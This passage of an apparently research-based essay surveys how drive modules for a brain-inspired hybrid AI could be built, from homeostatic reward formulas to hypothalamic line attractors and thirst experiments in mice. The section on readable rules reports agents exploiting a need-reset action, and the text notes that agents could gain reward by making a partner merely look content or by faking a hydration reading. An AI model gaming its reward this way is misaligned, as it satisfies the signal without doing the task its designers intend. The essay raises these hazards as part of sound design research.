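With a plain sum of squares, the reward for meeting one need doesn't depend on the others. A drink that raises water from 60 to 80 gives a reward of 1,200 whether sodium is at 90 or at 60. Real needs do interfere with each other. Hunger reduces interest in sex, for instance, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this by choosing exponents with *n* > *m* > 1. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the same drink gives a reward of about 1,190 when sodium is at 90, but only about 610 when sodium is at 60. The designer therefore has to choose the right exponents as well as the right set points.

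Even with sensible rewards, a system must decide which need to pursue and when to switch. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues) treats each motivation as a state the system can settle into. Another option is to train a separate learner for each need and let the learners compete to choose the next action. Yoshida and colleagues cite work by Dulberg and others in which this arrangement learned more efficiently in complicated environments. It isn't clear which approach is closer to biology. *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation* (Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez, 2025) argues that the brain settles conflicts partly in local circuits and partly across many layers, but acknowledges that the overall mechanism "remains mysterious".

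Curiosity is harder to fit into the formula because it has no obvious set point. Drinking can restore the body's water to the right level, but nobody knows the right level of novelty, or what quantity an animal restores by playing. Keramati and Gutkin list novelty among the rewards that their theory doesn't cover. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes curiosity bonuses, which depend on external signals, from rewards based on the state of the body.

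The simplest solution is to leave curiosity out of the drive formula and add a separate bonus for new experiences. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin consider this compatible with homeostatic reward. Some designers have instead invented a set point. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives an agent target levels for internal variables such as stress, and penalises it by half the squared distance from them. When stress is too high, the agent learns faster to correct the cause.

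Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, compared the two approaches in a small grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version gave the agent a need to explore that grew with time and shrank whenever it saw a new view. The other gave it a bonus for views it had rarely seen during that attempt. Agents with the bonus learned to solve the task in 17 of 20 training runs. Agents with the need did so in 11 of 20 when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast. The bonus had a smaller advantage in a larger grid, with 8 successes against 6 for the slower need. The study tested only one formula in one type of puzzle, but it suggests that modeling curiosity as a need like thirst can make it less useful.

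### Writing a social drive

Social needs also fall outside Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, but a designer can at least write down a need for company. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gave simulated animals an energy level with a set point of 0.7 and a "Socialness" level with a set point of 0.8. The urge to eat or to touch another animal is

urge = (set point − current level) × (1 + availability)

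where availability measures how much food or company the animal can perceive. Suppose that both levels are at 0.5, food is available at level 1 and no other animal is in sight. The urge to eat is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the urge to touch is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the animal eats even though its social deficit is larger.

In some of Khan's animals, the energy set point also moves. A stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol lowers it when conditions get worse, so the animals make do with less food. A second signal, modelled on oxytocin, makes them more resistant to stress after friendly contact. In groups of six, animals with these adjustments survived better than those with fixed set points.

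However, a need for company is very different from kindness. In Khan's model, touch can be either grooming or aggression, and a stressed animal may attack a lower-ranked one. Both kinds of touch raise the attacker's Socialness, by an amount that increases with its stress. So an animal can relieve its loneliness by hurting another. That may be a reasonable model of some animal societies, but copying the rule into a hybrid because it seemed friendly would be a serious mistake.

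Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried to get agents to help each other. In their simplest world, one agent controls all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with a 10% chance per step unless the agent eats. The researchers compared an agent that regulates only its own energy, one that can also see its partner's energy, and one whose drive includes its partner's:

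*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Low energy contributes about 3.0 to an agent's drive and high energy about 0.05, so a hungry agent that feeds itself lowers its drive by about 2.9. Feeding a hungry partner lowers a coupled agent's drive by about 1.5. Without the coupling, passing food brings no reward and risks the agent's own energy.

Only the coupled agents learned to help. Seeing a hungry partner alone did not lead agents to help, even though the episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps. Agents with coupling alone helped indiscriminately because they couldn't see when their partner needed food. Coupled agents that could also see their partner's energy passed food more often when it was low.

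In a further test, the agents had to infer each other's energy from a kind of facial expression. Each agent trained a decoder on its own expressions, then used it to read its partner's. In a world where food had to be carried across a row of squares, coupled agents kept the pair alive for more than 2,100 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that only observed. But both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way, which made the partner's expressions easy to read. Coupled agents also managed about 1,600 steps with a random, untrained decoder, so much of their success didn't depend on understanding the partner correctly.

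Sanyal (2026) got a similar result in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* with a different kind of agent, which plans by predicting its own future internal state. In a one-step test, the agent switched from eating food to passing it once the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Switching off the coupling, or scrambling the partner information it carried, ended the helping. When the agents used energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed that they would rescue their partners.

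Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that care could arise without such coupling. They argue that a vulnerable agent that must survive for a long time in a dangerous world will learn that its future depends on others, and so will protect them. Yoshida and Man's results offer little support for this. In one of their worlds, either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, but uncoupled agents didn't learn to help.

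That world was not a fair test of the theory, though, because each agent had an accident only about once every 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit that far away is discounted to almost nothing. Agents that planned further ahead might cooperate more. But an agent that helps others only because it may need them later has little reason to help anyone who can't help it in return, so the coupling seems a better starting point for designers who want kind agents.

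When an agent infers its partner's needs from expressions, its reward depends on how the partner looks, so making the partner look content would earn as much reward as feeding it. Agents had no way to do this in Yoshida and Man's small worlds, but they would in the real world.

### When a readable rule is wrong

A hand-built drive module is attractive mainly because people can inspect all of it. They can see that Khan's rules reward aggression, or work out what Yoshida and Man's agent gains from feeding its partner, without running either system. If a rule has bad effects, they can change it and leave the rest alone. Neither is easy with a trained network, or with a hypothalamus copied from biology that nobody fully understands.

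But some mistakes are easy to miss even when the rule is short. During eLife's review of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, someone objected that overeating and drug use contradict a theory built on bodily balance. The published paper models overeating by adding a bonus *T* to the reward for especially tasty food. With a squared drive, this has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/2*K*. In the earlier example, a bonus of 400 for a flavoured drink worth 20 water would make the system behave as if its set point for water were 110. That set point appears nowhere in the code, and a designer who added the bonus just to make the system prefer one drink might not expect it to change how much the system drinks.

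Readable rules can also lead to surprising behaviour once a system learns from them. In Metoyer's main experiment, agents in the key-and-door world had needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and drive was the sum of the squares of those needs. Metoyer then gave them an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. This seemed fairly safe in theory, because the same cancellation that stops an agent from gaining by making itself thirsty also caps the total reward from satisfying needs, here at 0.75. An agent that solved the task and used the reset once or twice could earn at least 1.46 on every layout tested.

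The agents nevertheless solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. They kept their needs low but otherwise behaved almost at random. The reward formula still favoured solving the task, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. The problem came from how a standard learning algorithm responded to easy relief. A hybrid could have the same problem if it found a way to change its hydration reading without drinking.

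Metoyer fixed this by penalising the agents 0.1 for each reset, which restored success in all 20 runs. A penalty of 0.01 left success at 3 of 20. This supports the case for readable rules, because adding one number corrected the behaviour. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small. Across the whole project, 9 of Metoyer's 23 advance hypotheses were wrong, even though Metoyer had written the reward and the world was only a small grid. Designers of a hybrid should therefore expect to find many of their mistakes by testing the complete system.

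Testing helps only if the designers know what the right behaviour is. For thirst, they can compare the system with a healthy animal, but they have no equivalent measurement of how much one person's distress should matter to another. Yoshida and Man simply picked the 0.5 in their formula.

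## Emulating the hypothalamus and brainstem

Designers who copy a real hypothalamus and brainstem don't have to pick numbers like Yoshida and Man's 0.5. The weight a person gives to someone else's distress presumably comes from existing circuits, so an accurate copy would have the same weight even if nobody knew its value. But someone has to measure those circuits first, and there are a great many of them.

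### Many kinds of neuron, few of each

In 2023, several groups completed cell atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells into types by their active genes and record where each type occurs. One atlas describes more than 5,300 types, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Cell Atlases Reveal Untold Variety in the Brain and Beyond* (2023). Most of the variety was deep in the brain, and the cortex was fairly uniform. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to contain at least as many kinds of neuron as any other region, and one of them, Richard Masland, thought it might have 1,000. In The Scientist's *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*, Zeng, a member of one atlas team, said the researchers had assumed other regions would be similar to the cortex. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reported the same pattern in humans, whose brainstem and hypothalamus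 have many more types of neuron than the cortex.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types. They describe the relationship as a power law:

*T* = *cN*ᵅ

Here *N* is the number of neurons in a region, *T* is the number of types, *c* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast *T* increases as *N* grows. α is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With hypothetical exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, a learning region with ten times as many neurons as another learning region would have about 3 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons as another steering region would have about 32 times as many.

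An exponent above 1 is a strong claim because it means that larger steering regions have more types per neuron. Even joining ten equal regions with no types in common would give an exponent of exactly 1, since neurons and types would both increase tenfold. An exponent above 1 can't hold indefinitely, because a region can't have more types than neurons, and the type counts also depend on how finely the researchers divide their clusters. The safer finding that types increase much faster in one subsystem than in the other is enough to justify treating the two differently.

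The steering subsystem is only about 4% of the brain by Byrnes's estimate, but it will be laborious to specify because many of its small parts, unlike patches of cortex, will need their own models. Chen and Macosko compare these circuits to business logic, the part of a company's software that handles particular rules such as tax codes. Even swallowing, which they count as one of hundreds of built-in patterns, needs a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in the right order and tracks breathing so that food stays out of the airway.

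Most cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem are rare. In a population of a few thousand neurons, a 30% loss is only a few hundred cells, which standard counting methods would probably miss. An emulation could leave out a whole population with almost no effect on its average accuracy. The omission might still be serious, because stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation.

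The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory well, but Chen and Macosko's review is not independent support for it. They credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain and thank him for help with the writing. The counts themselves come from measurements of gene activity, which don't depend on the theory. But other explanations of the pattern are possible.

### Disputes over the division

Anyone emulating the steering subsystem has to decide which brain structures to include. Byrnes assigns the amygdala, best known for its role in fear, to the learning subsystem, so a copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave it out, and a cortical predictor usually would too. But Byrnes also points to a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. A hybrid without an amygdala might also lack much of a normal person's emotional life, even if its copy of the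 hypothalamus were excellent.

The striatum would also be missing from both components. Byrnes places it on the learning side, as do Chen and Macosko, who do so because it consists of many copies of a few kinds of cell. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects most thought assessors to be in the striatum or closely related regions. Cortical predictors therefore omit part of the learning side as well as the steering side. A hybrid would need either a predictor trained on more than the cortex or a third component for the learning regions beneath it.

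The pallidum, which receives much of the striatum's output, is harder to place. Chen and Macosko assign it to steering, while Byrnes's shorter definition mentions only the hypothalamus and brainstem. Dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, so they count as steering on either definition, but the prediction errors they signal depend on expectations the animal has learned. Byrnes accepts that signals from the cortex and its neighbours enter the calculation of these errors. He considers it somewhat arbitrary which subsystem to credit when a connection between the two does something important.

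Steering circuits also change with experience, which is a bigger problem for an emulation than a disputed border. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the relative strength of innate drives. They compare this to a program updating its variables, rather than to the wholesale adjustment of connections in the cortex. That comparison may be too simple, because *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* itself cites a study in which leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, rapidly rewired feeding circuits. It also cites a study that traced a change in an innate social behaviour to long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus. Neuroscientists usually study this lasting increase in the strength of connections as a basis of memory.

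Asterisk replies that the steering subsystem rewires far less than the cortex does. That is probably true, but an emulation still has to model the changes that do occur. Even a perfect scan would capture one individual's drives on one day, so the module would also need rules for how puberty, weight gain or a lost fight alter them.

Other critics compare this account to the triune brain, Paul MacLean's theory that evolution added an emotional brain and then a thinking one on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes argues that both subsystems are ancient, and that even fruit flies have a learning region, the mushroom body. Chen and Macosko give a similar answer and add that the steering subsystem supplies compassion and curiosity as well as hunger. These replies answer the evolutionary objection,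 but they don't show that compassion starts in the hypothalamus. Some readers of Byrnes's work have wondered whether curiosity, at least, comes from how the cortex is organised.

The neuroscientist David Linden regards the brain's two systems for processing sight as clumsy design. Byrnes replies that an innate escape reflex couldn't rely on the visual cortex, because nothing in the genome determines which cortical neurons will learn to detect an approaching bird. If Byrnes is right, an emulated drive module would need its own visual, auditory and taste inputs, and copies of the circuits that process them.

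### Copying the structure

One way to build the module is to map its neurons and connections. Gersema's *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network* describes a network map of the rat hypothalamus that Joel Hahn and colleagues at the University of Southern California made from 40 years of published data. The map divides each side of the hypothalamus into 65 regions. The data indicated that nearly 8,000 of the 16,770 possible one-way connections among these 130 regions exist.

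That network is unusually dense, so the map can constrain a model only modestly, ruling out about half of the possible connections. The map also records connections only between whole regions, so it can't show which of the many types of neuron in one region connect to which types in another.

The map shows two large subnetworks on each side, one mainly controlling behaviour and the other mainly controlling the body. The most connected regions are in the second. Inhibition dominates, especially in those regions. Hahn compares the hypothalamus to water behind a dam, ready to flow when the gates open, though he says the functional consequences are unknown. If the comparison is right, a modest error in the strength of inhibition in an emulation could release a behaviour that a real animal would suppress.

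Cell atlases add detail that the network map lacks. For the human hypothalamus, researchers measured gene activity in 433,369 cells from 11 donors, then located the cell types on nine slices of tissue. *From identity to function*, a 2025 review, reports that they found 452 clusters of cells. A modeller can use the gene data to look up which neurons produce a chemical messenger and which have receptors for it, and so identify possible signals even between neurons that have no direct connection.

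In mice, researchers have begun to combine these kinds of data. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types*, from October 2025, links the types of neuron in one part of the hypothalamus to their positions and to where their fibres end. An emulation would need similar data for every part of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It would also need the strength of each connection and how each cell type responds to its inputs, which gene activity indicates only indirectly.

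### Copying the dynamics

The other way is to record a circuit's activity and fit a model that behaves the same way, as researchers do with cortical predictors. Until recently this was barely possible for the deep brain. The neuroscientist Ann Kennedy told The Transmitter (2025) that researchers had only fairly recently gained tools to record and stimulate single cells in regions involved in survival. David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has produced some of the best results by studying a small part of the mouse hypothalamus that controls aggression.

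Stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks, but few of them fire specifically during an attack. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for an explanation in the activity of the whole population. They fitted a model with seven or eight hidden variables to recordings from six mice as the mice met other males or females.

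The model contained an approximate line attractor, the kind of circuit that held a running total in Qian and colleagues' simulations. Its stable states form a continuous line. A push along the line moves the network to a new state, where it tends to stay, while the effect of a push in any other direction soon disappears. Real networks leak, so a push of size *x*(0) along the line gradually fades:

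*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) e^(−*t*/τ)

The time constant τ measures how slowly the push fades. If τ is 100 seconds, 82% of the push remains after 20 seconds, but if τ is 5 seconds, 2% remains.

In Nair and colleagues' model, one hidden variable had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the others. It accounted for 19.5% of the variation in activity and drew on about a fifth of the neurons. On a normalised scale, its average value was 0.30 when a mouse sniffed a rival, 0.66 when it mounted the rival to show dominance, and 0.82 when it attacked. Attacks lasted about 5 seconds, but the model stayed in its attack-prone state for about 80 seconds at a time. More aggressive mice also had longer time constants. These results suggest that the variable tracks a lasting mood, because a signal for the movements of fighting would have stopped between attacks.

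This is encouraging for emulation because a few numbers described much of the activity of a complicated group of neurons. But the method may not work as well elsewhere. Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, during mating. Many neurons there each responded to one action, such as mounting.

The study also fitted a small model to recordings of only some of the neurons, a weakness Qian and colleagues warned about. The apparent line attractor might have been an artefact, or the neurons might have been following a slow signal from another region. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested these possibilities by stimulating the neurons directly.

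The equipment required the mice to keep their heads still, so the researchers had them watch other males fight instead of fighting themselves. Watching produced activity similar to fighting, and in a separate test with freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons contributing to the attractor were the same in both cases. The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to activate five of these neurons for 2 seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses. In a simple leaky attractor with a time constant of 100 seconds, three equal pulses would produce peaks of about 1, 1.8 and 2.5. The real activity also rose with each pulse and levelled off after the third.

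Activating five neurons that contributed to a faster variable had only a brief effect. When the researchers first pushed the network along the line and then activated these neurons, the network returned to its new position on the line rather than its starting point. Activating neurons that contributed to neither variable did not move the network in either direction.

The researchers also stimulated 25 attractor neurons one at a time in eight mice. In about 36% of the measured pairs of attractor neurons, one clearly influenced the other. Differences in the strength of these influences explained 87% of the variation between mice in how slowly the activity faded. This is much stronger evidence than recordings could provide that the local network helps sustain the activity, though a loop through other parts of the brain might also contribute. The stimulation didn't visibly change the mice's behaviour,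 so the experiment didn't establish that moving along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

A drive module also needs outputs, which are a large gap in the functional route. In The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, Anderson said other neurons must be reading the attractor, but researchers still have to find out where those neurons are and what information they extract.

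### Slow chemical signals

The wiring alone would not have been enough to predict how long the aggressive state lasts. Vinograd and colleagues simulated networks with different kinds of connection. Ordinary fast connections, whose effects last about a tenth of a second, couldn't sustain activity long enough in a network as densely linked as the one they had measured. Connections with effects lasting around 20 seconds could, if strong inhibition stopped activity from growing uncontrollably. The most likely source of such slow effects is neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that can act on distant cells. A wiring diagram may show where a neuron's fibres go without showing which peptides it releases or which cells can detect them.

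Later experiments supported this explanation. The Transmitter reports that when Anderson's group used gene editing to stop the aggression neurons from detecting the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin, the line attractor didn't form and the mice became less aggressive. In female mice, a line attractor in the same part of the hypothalamus tracks sexual arousal. It depends on oestrogen and progesterone, so it exists only on some days of the reproductive cycle. A scan taken on a day when it is absent might give a misleading picture of the drive even if it contained every connection.

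Hunger changes the aggression attractor too. Mice became more aggressive the longer they went without food, until they were starving, when aggression fell. Neural activity in hungry mice entered the attractor sooner and moved along it more slowly, while in starving mice the attractor disappeared. Researchers who fitted a model of aggression only to well-fed mice would miss these changes, so they can't safely emulate each drive separately and then combine them.

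Some messengers affect many circuits. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, the hormone that several weight-loss drugs imitate. Parts of the learning subsystem involved in craving have these receptors too. An emulated module would need to calculate the levels of many such chemicals over minutes, hours and days, as well as the firing of its neurons from moment to moment.

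The structural and functional routes are therefore more useful together than alone. Recordings show how a circuit behaves in the conditions researchers tested, while data on wiring and receptors suggest which other conditions might change its behavior. So far, Anderson's group has made the most progress on one small region that drives aggression, though most people would want to give an AI other drives first.

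### Would better brain maps help?

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, because it should help most with the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the cortex, the strengths and patterns of connections largely reflect what an individual has learned. Mapping them is like reading the weights of a trained neural network, which gives only indirect clues about the algorithm that trained it. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, much of the wiring is the innate circuitry that researchers want to understand.

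Byrnes also thinks that many of these circuits remain unmapped because few researchers have a reason to spend years on each one. The hunger circuits are an exception because obesity attracts a lot of research. Cheap, automated mapping would cover the neglected circuits too, and Byrnes would especially like it to record peptides and their receptors.

Byrnes also wants these circuits mapped early for safety reasons, because he expects people to start building powerful AI almost as soon as they understand the cortex's learning algorithms. He argues that neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms now mostly study the cortex and other learning regions. The hybrid's cortical predictors result from the same preference for studying the cortex.

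Byrnes doesn't think a wiring diagram would be enough to simulate a brain region. Researchers would also need an idea of what the region is for, a plausible account of how it serves that purpose, and a lot of time to fit the evidence together. They already have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's small brain, but mammal brains are much harder to map. When Byrnes hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, an engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse brain map within about ten years was somewhat optimistic. People still had to correct the automated maps by hand.

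Human data on how these circuits behave are scarcer still. The human hypothalamus atlas came from donated tissue, which can reveal cell types but not how the cells respond when a person drinks or is insulted. Vinograd and colleagues' experiment required genetically modified mice with lenses implanted deep in their brains, which nobody could do to human volunteers. According to The Transmitter, researchers don't yet know whether line attractors underlie emotional states in people. Patients occasionally receive electrical stimulation in the hypothalamus or midbrain for medical reasons, and Chen and Macosko cite cases in which they then felt despair, shame or déjà vu. These cases show that the deep brain can affect complicated human emotions, but they are far too few and imprecise to build a model from.

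An emulated drive module would therefore have to rely heavily on animal data, at least at first. How well that would work probably depends on the drive. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* compared 413 clusters of human neurons with 320 from mice and found no match for 131 (32%) of the human clusters. Some of the mismatch arose because the two datasets covered slightly different areas. But even among 91 human clusters from three areas that both had sampled well, about a third had no mouse equivalent. The atlas of the paraventricular hypothalamus, however, found close similarities between the two species, notably among neurons that release hormones.

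Whether or not two neurons' genes match doesn't settle whether they produce the same drive. Still, the evidence gives more reason to trust a rodent model of thirst than a rodent model of friendship. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits behind loneliness in mice, which make isolated animals seek company. That is a useful start, but human kindness involves much more than wanting company. Byrnes worries that people's innate social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

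Byrnes expects that if researchers emulated a human cortex before they understood these drives, the emulation might be as clever as the original person but deranged. He tentatively suggests running it for a minute or so, asking it what feels wrong, and using the answer to improve the drives. A cortical predictor might not help much with this, because it learned from recordings of people whose drives worked normally and so could easily answer that it felt fine.

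## How drives would change cortical activity

A drive module affects a cortical predictor only through the connection between them, so designers have to decide which cortical variables each drive should change, how strongly, and in which direction. Real brains are the obvious guide, although the hypothalamus influences the cortex by several routes at once.

### Routes from the hypothalamus to the cortex

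Some hypothalamic neurons send fibres directly to the cortex. *Anatomical organization of MCH connections with the pallidum and dorsal striatum* describes extensive projections throughout the cortex from neurons that make melanin-concentrating hormone, a messenger involved in feeding. Neurons that make orexin (also called hypocretin), which helps keep animals awake, also project to the cortex, according to the review *Hypocretin*.

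Thirst signals take a longer route. Neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that samples the blood, respond when body fluids become too salty. They excite the median preoptic nucleus in the hypothalamus, which relays the signal to many other areas. *From Thirst to Satiety* cites tracing studies in rodents that followed these signals through the thalamus, the brain's main relay to the cortex, to the insula and cingulate cortex, which are involved in sensing and regulating the body.

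The hypothalamus also acts through small groups of brainstem neurons whose fibres spread over much of the brain. Orexin neurons project to the ventral tegmental area, which releases dopamine, and to the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline. However, a signal that reaches one of these areas may not continue to the cortex. Del Cid-Pellitero and Garzón (2014), in *Hypocretin1/orexinA-immunoreactive axons form few synaptic contacts on rat ventral tegmental area neurons*, found that orexin fibres in rats make few synapses on the ventral tegmental neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex.

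A drive can add to a neuron's input, or it can change the neuron's gain, which is how strongly the neuron responds to its other inputs. Suppose a picture of food gives a neuron an input of 4. If hunger adds 1, the total input is 5 with the picture and 1 without it. If hunger doubles the gain, the effective input is 8 with the picture and 0 without it.

Connections from the thalamus mostly add input to cortical neurons, because they excite them through fast synapses. Noradrenaline and dopamine mainly change gain. Peptides such as orexin can do either, usually over longer periods. The effect of a drive can also be much more selective than a general increase in gain.

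Hunger strengthens dopamine neurons' responses to food cues. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, but more strongly to the food tone when the mice were hungry and to the water tone when they were thirsty. Artificially activating hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice increased the response to the food tone and did not change the response to the water tone.

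A general rise in the dopamine neurons' excitability would have increased both responses. Mamaligas and colleagues therefore suspect that hunger acts earlier, either on the fibres that carry food information to these neurons or during sensory processing. One possible route runs from the hunger neurons through the thalamus and amygdala to the cortex. A drive module that simply multiplied all the predictor's activity by the current hunger level would not reproduce this selectivity.

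Hunger can have opposite effects in different brain regions. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* reports that the same hunger neurons raise dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens in response to food but lower it in the tail of the striatum when a mouse explores a new object. So if a model represents hunger as a single number, the effect of that number would have to be excitatory on some targets and suppressive on others.

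### Human connections

Most of this anatomical evidence comes from rodents. The most detailed imaging evidence in humans comes from *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025), in which Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues scanned 104 resting adults with 7-tesla functional MRI. The 1.1-millimetre resolution was fine enough to divide the hypothalamus into four subregions by the similarity of their activity. The researchers then measured how closely each subregion's activity rose and fell with that of 360 cortical areas.

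All four subregions correlated more strongly with a network of mainly frontal, midline and limbic areas, including the insula and much of the cingulate cortex (average correlation about 0.12), than with a network dominated by sensory and movement areas (about 0.03). This suggests that designers should connect a drive module mainly to the frontal and limbic parts of a predictor. That is inconvenient because the best single-neuron predictors cover visual cortex.

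Even the stronger correlation, 0.12, is small, with the signals sharing only about 1.4% of their variation. Noise probably weakens it, because the hypothalamus is small and deep and so hard to image. The correlations also don't indicate direction, and some of the coupling may come from the prefrontal cortex influencing the hypothalamus. The subregion with the weakest links can still matter. It probably contains the arcuate nucleus, which has the hunger neurons that Mamaligas and colleagues activated in mice. These neurons may have a large effect through intermediate areas that is barely detectable in resting correlations.

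*Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* proposes a causal chain for human thirst that starts in the median preoptic nucleus and passes through three large brain networks, beginning with the default mode network, before affecting people's intention to drink. Its evidence is a statistical analysis of brain scans, which can show that the data fit this chain but not that each link causes the next. Showing causation requires switching a drive on, which researchers have done in mice.

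### Switching thirst on in sated mice

*Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (Allen, Chen et al., 2019) provides the best evidence that a simple signal can put much of the brain into a motivated state. The researchers recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions across 21 mice, including parts of the cortex, thalamus, hypothalamus, striatum and midbrain. Over 87 sessions, thirsty mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. Licking a spout produced water after only one of the odours. The mice completed an average of 226 trials per session before they had drunk enough and stopped responding. The researchers then presented the odours about 78 more times.

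In thirsty mice, the odour that signalled water set off activity that began in smell-related areas within about 150 milliseconds and spread to every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came at around 860 milliseconds. In sated mice, the same odour caused only a brief response, and the mice didn't lick.

Thirst also changed brain activity before any odour arrived. The baseline firing of 8,395 neurons, or 35% of the total, tracked whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. As the mice became sated, 3,811 of these neurons fired faster and 4,584 fired more slowly. The researchers summarised the difference as a single direction in the space of all the neurons' firing rates, which they called the State mode. It was almost at right angles to the directions that represented the odours and the licking. The single direction is encouraging for a hybrid, because a module that shifts activity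 in one fixed direction would be fairly simple to build.

Once seven of the mice were sated, the researchers used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in the subfornical organ. The mice began working for water again, responding to 94% of the water odours, compared with 97% when naturally thirsty. Activity across the brain also moved back towards its thirsty pattern. The stimulation increased firing in 67% of the neurons that had slowed down as the mice became sated, and reduced it in 71% of those that had sped up. When the light went off, behaviour and most of the activity returned to the sated state.

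The return to thirst was incomplete. Activity shifted along the State mode only to its level at the end of the natural thirsty period, when the mice had nearly drunk enough. The researchers also trained a decoder for each region to tell thirsty from sated activity. During stimulation, the decoders classified activity in orbitofrontal, insular and secondary motor cortex as thirsty, but activity in prelimbic, infralimbic and retrosplenial cortex as sated. Allen and colleagues suggest that these last three areas may have tracked how much the mouse had recently drunk. But each of the six areas had only one to three recordings, so chance may account for some of the difference.

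The experiment shows that a small group of neurons can change activity across much of the brain. It doesn't show which of these changes were necessary for drinking. Allen and colleagues think only some of the regions are necessary for such a simple task. They leave open whether the signal spreads through fast synapses or slower chemical messengers, and whether the State mode represents thirst specifically or just arousal.

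A follow-up from the same laboratory makes arousal a less likely explanation. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, let hungry and thirsty mice choose between liquid food and water. They found a direction of brain activity that separated upcoming food and water choices. Activating thirst neurons while no food or water was available moved activity towards the water end, which general arousal wouldn't explain. This part of the study used only two mice.

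The follow-up also showed that a drive doesn't always have the same effect. When the mice were about equally hungry and thirsty, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. Ten seconds of thirst stimulation sometimes made hungry mice switch from food to water, and their preference for water could last at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. Richman and colleagues explain this with a landscape of brain activity that has one valley for seeking food and another for seeking water. Thirst deepens the water valley, but the activity may stay in the food valley until random fluctuations carry it over the ridge.

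A hybrid model would need random fluctuations like those in a mouse's brain to switch between seeking food and seeking water. Many cortical models, including Wang and colleagues' model of mouse visual cortex, predict the expected response without the randomness of real neurons. If such a model were connected to a drive module, it could remain in a food-seeking state long after a mouse would have gone for a drink.

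### The interface as an equation

In its simplest form, the interface adds one term to the predictor:

**c**(*t* + 1) = *f*(**c**(*t*), **s**(*t*)) + *B* **d**(*t*)

Here **c** is the state of the cortex, **s** is the sensory input and **d** is the list of drives. The function *f* is the predictor, and *B* is a table of weights for how much each drive changes each cortical variable. A positive weight raises activity and a negative one lowers it. Five drives would need 102,420 weights for TRIBE v2's 20,484 cortical points. Far fewer numbers might be enough if each drive mostly acts along one direction, as thirst seems to.

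This equation treats drives as added inputs, but it can also produce something that looks like a change in gain. Suppose a neuron fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5, and its response equals the excess. A water odour that adds 1 produces no response alone, and neither does thirst that adds 1, but together they produce a response of 0.5. Allen and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as thirst setting the starting point from which the brain responds to an odour. A simple *B* may therefore be good enough for thirst if *f* captures the cortex's thresholds. For effects like those Richman and colleagues reported, *B* would probably have to depend on the current cortical state.

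Finding *B* requires recordings in which the drive changed. Take a cortex with one variable and one drive:

next *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.3*d*

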